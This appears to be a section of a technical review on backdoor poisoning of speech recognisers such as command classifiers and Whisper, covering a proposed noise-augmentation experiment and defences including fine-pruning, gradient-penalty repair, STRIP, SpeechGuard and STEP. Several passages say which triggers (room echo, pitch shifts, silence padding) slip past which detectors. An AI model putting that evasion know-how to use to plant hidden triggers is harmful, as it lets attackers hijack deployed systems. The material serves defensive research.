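As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of attack success rates for the same speech recogniser poisoned with and without ordinary noise augmentation. Lan and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but the attacker supplied the noise in it. The supposed trade-off between noise robustness and backdoor resistance is therefore untested in speech.

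A good experiment would start with a command classifier, because it is cheap to train many times. The attacker would use one recording of rain, and the researchers would train the same classifier on four versions of the data:

1. Clean recordings only, repeated so that the model trains on as many examples as in the other versions.
2. Recordings with added noise of many kinds, but no rain.
3. The same, with other recordings of rain in the noise library.
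4. The same, with the attacker's own recording in the noise library as well.

Every version would contain the same poisoned clips. In the last three, the program would add noise to those clips too, as a developer unaware of the attack would. Comparing the first two versions would show the general effect of noise training. The third would show whether other rain dilutes the trigger, and the fourth whether dilution works when the model cannot distinguish the added rain from the attacker's.

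The poisoning rate has to be low, because at 5% a rain trigger already works almost every time on a command classifier, so an increase could not show up. Rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% would leave room for the success rate to rise or fall. The researchers should also test both false and correct labels, since Weng and colleagues' effect may apply only to correct ones. They should test loud and quiet rain too, since noise may mask a quiet trigger.

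Four versions, three rates, two kinds of label, two levels of loudness and five repeats of each combination make 240 training runs. This is manageable, since Bartolini and colleagues carried out 500 fine-tuning runs on a small Whisper model. The repeats are important because results can vary widely between training runs, as they did for backdoors in Whisper that react to a person's voice. That variation was far larger than the standard error from the choice of test clips, which is only about one percentage point for a 90% success rate on 1,000 clips.

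The tests should include the attacker's recording in a quiet setting, the same recording with other noise, and new recordings of rain. An unpoisoned model should go through the same tests, because a recogniser that struggles in noise will sometimes output the target word by mistake. Without this control, noise training could seem to weaken the backdoor when it has only reduced ordinary errors.

If attack success falls only when the noise library contains rain, developers could defend against the attack by including many common sounds, although an attacker could respond by choosing a rare one. If success falls with any noise, ordinary noise training already gives some protection. If success rises, the first results to check are those for attacks with correct labels, because an increase there but not with false labels would match the narrower version of Weng and colleagues' finding.

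The same comparison is harder for large models. Researchers could fine-tune Whisper on poisoned data with and without added noise, but both versions would start from a model already trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. To measure the effect of that earlier training, they would need a second model of the same size and design trained only on clean speech, and training one would take far more compute than the 240 small runs.

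## Can triggers be found or removed without losing noise robustness?

Several defences can find or disable triggers in small command classifiers, at least when the trigger is an added sound. On speech without added noise, these defences reduce the classifier's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Studies rarely measure the reduction on noisy speech, so it is largely unknown.

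### Checking the files before training

The easiest defence is to know where each file comes from. A developer who gets Speech Commands from a third party can compute a checksum, a short number that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the checksum of the original publisher's copy. This exposes an altered copy, but it doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker, as in the robot dataset that Bartolini and colleagues describe. Noise and echo files need the same check, as does the program that mixes them into the speech, because it controls which sound is added to each word.

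The developer can also count how often each background sound occurs with each label. In the earlier example with ten words, there were 500 poisoned rainy clips labelled "left" and 4,500 correctly labelled rainy clips. If rain had nothing to do with the word, about 500 of the 5,000 rainy clips would be labelled "left", give or take 21 (one standard deviation). The actual count is 950, so the poisoning is detectable even if the correctly labelled clips stop the backdoor from working.

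To count, the developer has to know which clips contain rain. The program can log the sounds it adds, and a classifier of everyday sounds can label the rest. Some links between sound and label are harmless. In Speech Commands, for example, running water occurs with the label "silence" because that class consists of background noise. The count also misses any trigger that the sound classifier has no category for, such as a converted voice. Free-form transcription has no short list of labels to count.

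*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that this difficulty is general. Without assumptions about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. The paper's detection method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and detection is mathematically guaranteed if that assumption holds.

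An older assumption is that poisoned clips are outliers. A common filter trains a model on the suspect data, takes the internal features f(x) of every clip with a given label, and computes

score(x) = (v · (f(x) − μ))²

where μ is the average of the features and v is the direction in which they vary most. The developer discards the clips with the highest scores and trains again. In Chen and colleagues' command test, a filter of this type caught 1.2% of the poisoned clips, when discarding as many clips at random would have caught about 15%. A likely reason is that they had poisoned 10% of the data. With ten equally common words, that makes about half of the target label's clips poisoned, and half of a group can't be outliers.

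Legitimate noisy clips make this screening harder. After noise augmentation, the clips of one word range from quiet to very noisy, and v may point from the quiet clips to the noisy ones. The filter would then discard the noisiest legitimate clips, which contribute most to robustness, and keep the poisoned ones. Screening the files before adding noise avoids part of the problem, but volunteers' recordings already contain rain and traffic.

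### Repairing a trained model

A developer who has only the finished model can try to remove the backdoor from its weights. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) prunes the neurons that respond least to inputs without the trigger, then trains the remaining network on trusted data. On a speech recogniser, this cut attack success from 77% to 2%, while accuracy on trigger-free inputs fell only from 99.0% to 98.8%. Training on trusted data without pruning left attack success at 44%.

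Fine-pruning did far worse in newer tests. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried it on command classifiers with 10% of their training data poisoned, giving the defender 5% of the clean data. They also tested a method of their own. They deleted neurons one at a time to see which ones the backdoor needed, and found that these tended to have larger gradients on clean clips than neurons serving only the normal task. (A gradient measures how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly.) Their method therefore penalises large gradients during fine-tuning:

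loss(θ) + λ · ‖∇loss(θ)‖

Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would take too long, so they approximate it:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights.
2. Move a copy of the model a small distance in the direction of g₁, which increases the loss, and compute the gradient g₂ there.
3. Update the original model with 0.3 · g₁ + 0.7 · g₂.

Each cell in the table gives average attack success, then benign accuracy, for ten command words.

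| Classifier (number of attacks) | No defence (%) | Fine-pruning (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (5) | 91.7 / 94.5 | 25.0 / 31.6 | 9.7 / 90.4 |
| LSTM (5) | 94.9 / 94.8 | 79.6 / 70.9 | 10.9 / 87.1 |
| Small convolutional network (3) | 99.6 / 90.6 | 65.0 / 63.2 | 32.2 / 80.6 |
| KWT (2) | 96.0 / 91.3 | 20.2 / 71.5 | 16.6 / 84.3 |
| EAT (2) | 99.5 / 95.5 | 0.0 / 10.0 | 2.9 / 95.1 |

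Fine-pruning reduced attack success on EAT to zero, but it left the model no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy among ten words. Judged by attack success alone, this would be the best result in the table. The difference from the 2018 figures may come from the different attacks and models, or from how many neurons each team removed. The later comparison also comes from a team that designed a competing method.

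The gradient penalty worked well against environmental sound, cutting the opportunistic attack's success on ResNet from 99.3% to 9.4% with ten words and from 99.6% to 4.5% with thirty. It also worked against the raised-pitch and converted-voice triggers of Cai and colleagues, which had largely resisted ordinary fine-tuning and pruning. It failed against the optimised trigger of Lan and colleagues on ResNet with thirty words, where attack success rose from 41.3% to 42.4%.

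Using more trusted data raised ResNet's benign accuracy after repair, from about 85% with 2% of the clean data to about 95% with 20%.

Zhou and colleagues did not test accuracy in noise. Repairing a model with a few trusted, quiet recordings could undo some of its noise training, because those recordings give it no practice with noise. Mixing noise into them should help. If that noise resembles the trigger, training on it with the correct labels would also weaken the backdoor.

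### Reconstructing the trigger

To find a small pattern that turns every input into label t, Neural Cleanse, the best-known reconstruction method, solves

minimise over m, p: average over x of L( F((1 − m) · x + m · p), t ) + λ · size(m)

Here p is the pattern, and the mask m, with values between 0 and 1, sets where and how strongly p replaces the input. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, that label is probably the target of a backdoor.

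This suits a sticker on an image or a click in a recording, but not an echo, because what an echo adds depends on the speech. In the short example from the section on noise-augmented training, the speech is 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the echo pattern is 1, 0, 0.5, and the echo adds 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.05. Halving the volume of the speech halves these values, and different words produce different values, so no fixed pattern p can stand in for all of them. Raising the pitch poses a similar problem, because the change depends on where a particular voice has its energy. These triggers also change the whole recording, so even an approximate mask would not be small.

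A defender could search for an echo pattern h instead, but would also have to search for changes in pitch, rhythm and every other way to alter a voice. The search is harder still for free transcription, because an attacker can make the system write any sentence, while a command classifier has only ten or twelve labels to check.

Finding a pattern that acts as a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in image and text models that nobody poisoned. Whisper's tendency to transcribe sounds without speech as "thank you for watching" looks like a natural counterpart in audio.

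No inspection of a finished model can rule out every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Using the backdoor requires a secret key, which tells its holder how to alter an input slightly. The proof therefore does not show that a backdoor is undetectable if an everyday sound, such as rain, can set it off by chance.

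### Disturbing the input during use

A device can also test each recording as it arrives. STRIP does this by mixing in other recordings, though Lan and colleagues' trigger evaded it. If someone says "yes" and the detector mixes in "seven", "bird" and "off", a normal classifier should become unsure. If the recording contains a trigger, the classifier should keep answering "left", because the trigger outweighs all the words.

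Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, tested STRIP on two classifiers of spoken digits, with random noise as the trigger. They made N = 100 disturbed copies of each input and computed the average entropy:

H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i y_ni · log2(y_ni)

where y_ni is the probability that the model gives label i for copy n. With ten labels, H is 3.32 when the model has no idea and close to 0 when it is certain. A value below a threshold raises an alarm. With the threshold set so that 3% of innocent clips caused false alarms, STRIP missed 5.3% of the triggered clips on one network and 5.5% on the other. Allowing only 0.5% false alarms raised the misses to between 9% and 10%.

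The formula measures the model's confidence in its answer for each copy, not whether the copies get the same answer, so a model that confidently gives a different word every time also has a low H. On the first network the threshold was 0.066, or roughly 99% confidence, so the model stayed that confident on 3% of the trigger-free clips even after mixing. A recogniser trained to cope with noise may stay confident on many more.

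### SpeechGuard

SpeechGuard, by Xin and Lv, first appeared as a 2024 conference paper, and the public manuscript dates from July 2026. It adapts STRIP to speech and then tries to repair the recordings it flags. The detector mixes each recording with 100 other clips at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, with the same scaling developers use for noise augmentation.

Xin and Lv tested a convolutional network and an LSTM on ten command words and on spoken digits. They poisoned 1% of the training data, and the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The table gives the share of triggered clips that the detector missed when it wrongly flagged 2% of trigger-free clips.

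| Trigger | Commands, convolutional (%) | Commands, LSTM (%) | Digits, convolutional (%) | Digits, LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 2.75 | 0 | 5.70 |
| Environmental sound | 1.10 | 11.15 | 0 | 11.05 |
| 6 kHz pulse | 0.40 | 7.50 | 0.20 | 6.80 |

Xin and Lv call the 6 kHz pulse ultrasonic, but people can easily hear that frequency. Environmental sound triggers, such as a whistle, were hard to detect on the LSTM. Detection missed 6.5% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate on commands, and 16.1% at a 1% rate.

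The repair step works like the denoisers described earlier. A network estimates a mask for the spectrogram that is 1 where the speech has more energy than the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Training it requires pairs of triggered and clean clips. Xin and Lv usually choose a clean clip with the same label as the triggered one, but they do not explain how a defender would know the true label of a recording whose output the attacker has changed.

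On the convolutional command classifier, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 98.8% to 4.1% for the environmental sound, and the model recognised 87.0% of words correctly. For random noise, the success rate fell to 2.3%, but the model recognised only 61.1% of words correctly. Random noise spreads over all the frequencies of speech, so masking it also removes much of the speech. Rain would probably behave more like random noise than like a whistle.

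The repair also lowers accuracy on trigger-free recordings that raise a false alarm. On the same classifier, the mask network trained for environmental sound lowered accuracy on these recordings from 97.0% to 86.4%, and the one for random noise lowered it from 96.9% to 60.4%. When only 5% of trigger-free recordings go through the repair, the random-noise network lowers overall accuracy on trigger-free recordings by 1.8 points. If half of all recordings from a noisy kitchen raised false alarms, it would lower accuracy there by about 18 points.

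### STEP

The detector in *STEP*, from March 2026, adds a second signal. It assumes that many triggers are both too stable and too fragile. They keep control of the output when other speech drowns out the words, yet lose it after a change that hardly affects a listener's understanding. For each recording, the detector does the following:

1. It mixes the recording with five random utterances at each of three strengths, and notes the share that changes the label.
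2. It distorts the recording in 11 ways, by adding noise or echo, removing echo, resampling, filtering out high frequencies or changing the speed. For each, it notes whether the label changes.
3. It compares both sets of results with those of innocent recordings and gives each an anomaly score.
4. It combines the scores, with more weight on the one that varies less among innocent recordings.

The combined score is

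score = (1 − β) · s_distort + β · s_mix, with β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_distort + 1/σ²_mix)

where σ² is the variance of each score on innocent recordings. The method needs only the model's final label, so a customer can use it on a commercial service without seeing inside. It runs the model 26 extra times per recording, though many of those runs can happen at once.

The main test used a model that identifies which of 251 people is reading from an audiobook. Seven attacks each poisoned 20% of the training data and succeeded at least 95.8% of the time. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed triggers are equally common.

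| Trigger | STRIP (%) | STEP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Environmental sound | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| High-frequency tone | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Raised pitch with a beep | 14.51 | 8.47 |
| Musical effect | 18.97 | 8.13 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 29.67 | 6.78 |
| Room echo | 30.19 | 7.53 |
| Average | 13.54 | 4.54 |

STEP scores a random triggered recording higher than a random untriggered one 97.92% of the time, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. STRIP already detects environmental sound triggers very well, so the gain comes from triggers that alter the voice or the room. For room echo, the mixing signal alone had an error of 43.9%, barely better than guessing, while the distortion signal alone had an error of 6.6%.

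Two of the other detectors in the comparison did no better than guessing. One of them, SCALE-UP, changes the volume, which has no effect on a model that first sets every recording to the same level.

On command recognition, the equal error rate was 4.4% with the same type of model, but 10.6% with a convolutional network and 11.7% with a recurrent one. Such rates make the detector hard to use when attacks are rare. If one recording in 10,000 contains a trigger and the equal error rate is 4.54%, the detector raises about 476 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

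A physical test of STEP used 180 recordings of triggered speech, played through a loudspeaker and captured on three phones. STEP detected every attack that worked. But the test included no trigger-free speech played in the same room, so it did not measure how often the room's echo and noise would cause false alarms.

STEP has not been tested on free transcription, where a little noise often changes a word or two. A developer using it there would have to decide how much change counts as suspicious.

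### When innocent speech is stable too

Noise robustness should affect the two signals in opposite ways. The mixing signal works only if mixing changes the output for speech without a trigger. A recogniser trained on noise at 10 dB has learned to keep its output the same at that level, and SpeechGuard disturbs recordings at the same level, so speech without a trigger could look triggered. Stronger mixing should help, because no recogniser can tell which of two equally loud voices to follow, while a loud trigger may still determine the output.

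The distortion signal depends on the output for innocent speech staying the same when the audio is distorted, so a robust recogniser should make it more reliable. But a trigger hardened with simulated rooms and noise would also survive distortion, leaving only the mixing signal, which noise robustness weakens. *STEP* argues that an attacker would struggle to evade both signals, because a trigger pervasive enough to survive distortion would also tend to dominate when mixed with other speech. The paper does not test this.

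Neither *STEP* nor SpeechGuard reports false alarms on innocent speech recorded in noise. Some Speech Commands clips contain household noise, but neither paper separates them out. Noisy speech could cause false alarms in two ways:

- If traffic makes "stop" barely recognisable, the slightest distortion may change the output, as it does for a fragile trigger.
- If an engine is so loud that the classifier answers "silence" whatever voice is mixed in, the output is as stable as it would be with a strong trigger.

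A developer could add noisy recordings to the trigger-free examples that the detector learns from. This should reduce false alarms, but the detector would then accept a wider range of behaviour as normal and might miss more triggers.

### Filters, enhancers and added silence

Low-pass filters stop ultrasonic tones, and *STEP* reports that low-pass filtering or resampling also disables the optimised trigger from *TrojanModel*'s attack on a speech-to-text system. No simple filter can separate rain from speech. A speech enhancer might, but it can harm recognition or, as in *Ouroboros*, contain a backdoor itself.

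Voice activity detection removes sounds between words, but it led to extra word errors in the Whisper tests. In PaddingBack, an attack on speaker recognition, Ye and colleagues padded recordings with silence or a "wrapped" copy of other samples from the recording. They report that two voice activity detectors, including Silero VAD, could not identify the padding. They show this for only two recordings, and do not report attack success after a detector has trimmed the audio.

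Bartolini and colleagues reply that Ye and colleagues give no sign of adjusting the detectors' threshold, chunk size or input volume, and so probably used the default settings. In Bartolini and colleagues' own tests on Whisper, these settings made a large difference. The objection is fair, but they did not test PaddingBack, and better settings might not stop it. The added stretch lasts only 37.5 milliseconds, little more than one of the 32-millisecond chunks they used. Detectors also often keep a short margin after speech to avoid cutting off the last sound, and the trigger could fit inside that margin.

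A simpler defence might be to trim every recording and pad it the same way, so that the length of the silence no longer carries information. Pruning did not help, because attack success fell sharply only after Ye and colleagues removed more than 90% of the neurons in the last layer, and by then accuracy had also fallen considerably.

### Looking for one known trigger

A detector can be simpler if the defender knows what to look for. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, screened accounts for the raised pitch and beep that Cai and colleagues had designed for command recognisers. They scored each recording by a weighted sum of its average pitch, its high-frequency energy and how much each varied. A small neural network then checked the accounts again. Attack success fell from at least 95%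 to 4.2% on audiobook voices, 11.1% on VoxCeleb (celebrities' voices from online videos) and 15.2% on the two combined. They put success against the same trigger at about 45% after fine-tuning and 65% after pruning.

The first screening wrongly flagged 28 of about 940 legitimate accounts in one collection and 30 of about 2,110 in the other. It set aside another 5% to 6% for a person to check. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest background noise as one cause. The numbers of accounts match VoxCeleb, which consists of online videos, and the audiobooks, respectively. The share of false flags was therefore about twice as high for the videos, which are usually noisier.

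Detecting a trigger by a rise in pitch would be harder in a command recogniser. Mohammadi and colleagues judge an account from ten three-second recordings, while a device has to decide from one word. A child's high voice or squealing brakes could be mistaken for the trigger, and a rain trigger would not raise the pitch at all.

### What to measure together

A developer can compare defences fairly by running the same recordings through the recogniser with and without each defence. The recordings should include quiet speech, speech in kinds of noise that neither the recogniser nor the detector has trained on, and both of these with the trigger added. An unpoisoned recogniser again serves as a control. For each defence, the developer would report:

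- word error rate on quiet speech and at several signal-to-noise ratios (or accuracy, for a command classifier);
- attack success rate, in quiet and in noise;
- false alarms on innocent speech, in quiet and in noise.

None of the defence studies in this section reports all of these. Zhou and colleagues report attack success and benign accuracy. Gao and colleagues, Xin and Lv, and *STEP* also report false alarms, but only on speech without deliberately added noise.

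If a device rejects every recording that raises an alarm, false alarms also belong in the error rate, because the user has to repeat the command. With a false alarm rate a and an error rate e on the recordings that pass, the share of innocent commands that fail is

a + (1 − a) · e

Suppose a command classifier misclassifies 5% of commands in quiet and 12% in noise, and its detector raises false alarms on 5% of quiet recordings and 30% of noisy ones. If rejected recordings count as failures, 9.75% of commands fail in quiet and 38.4% in noise. Reporting only the accuracy on accepted recordings would hide most of these failures.

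The detector's threshold has to stay the same in all these tests. If a developer sets a separate threshold for noisy recordings to keep false alarms at 5%, the effect of noise will appear only as more missed triggers.
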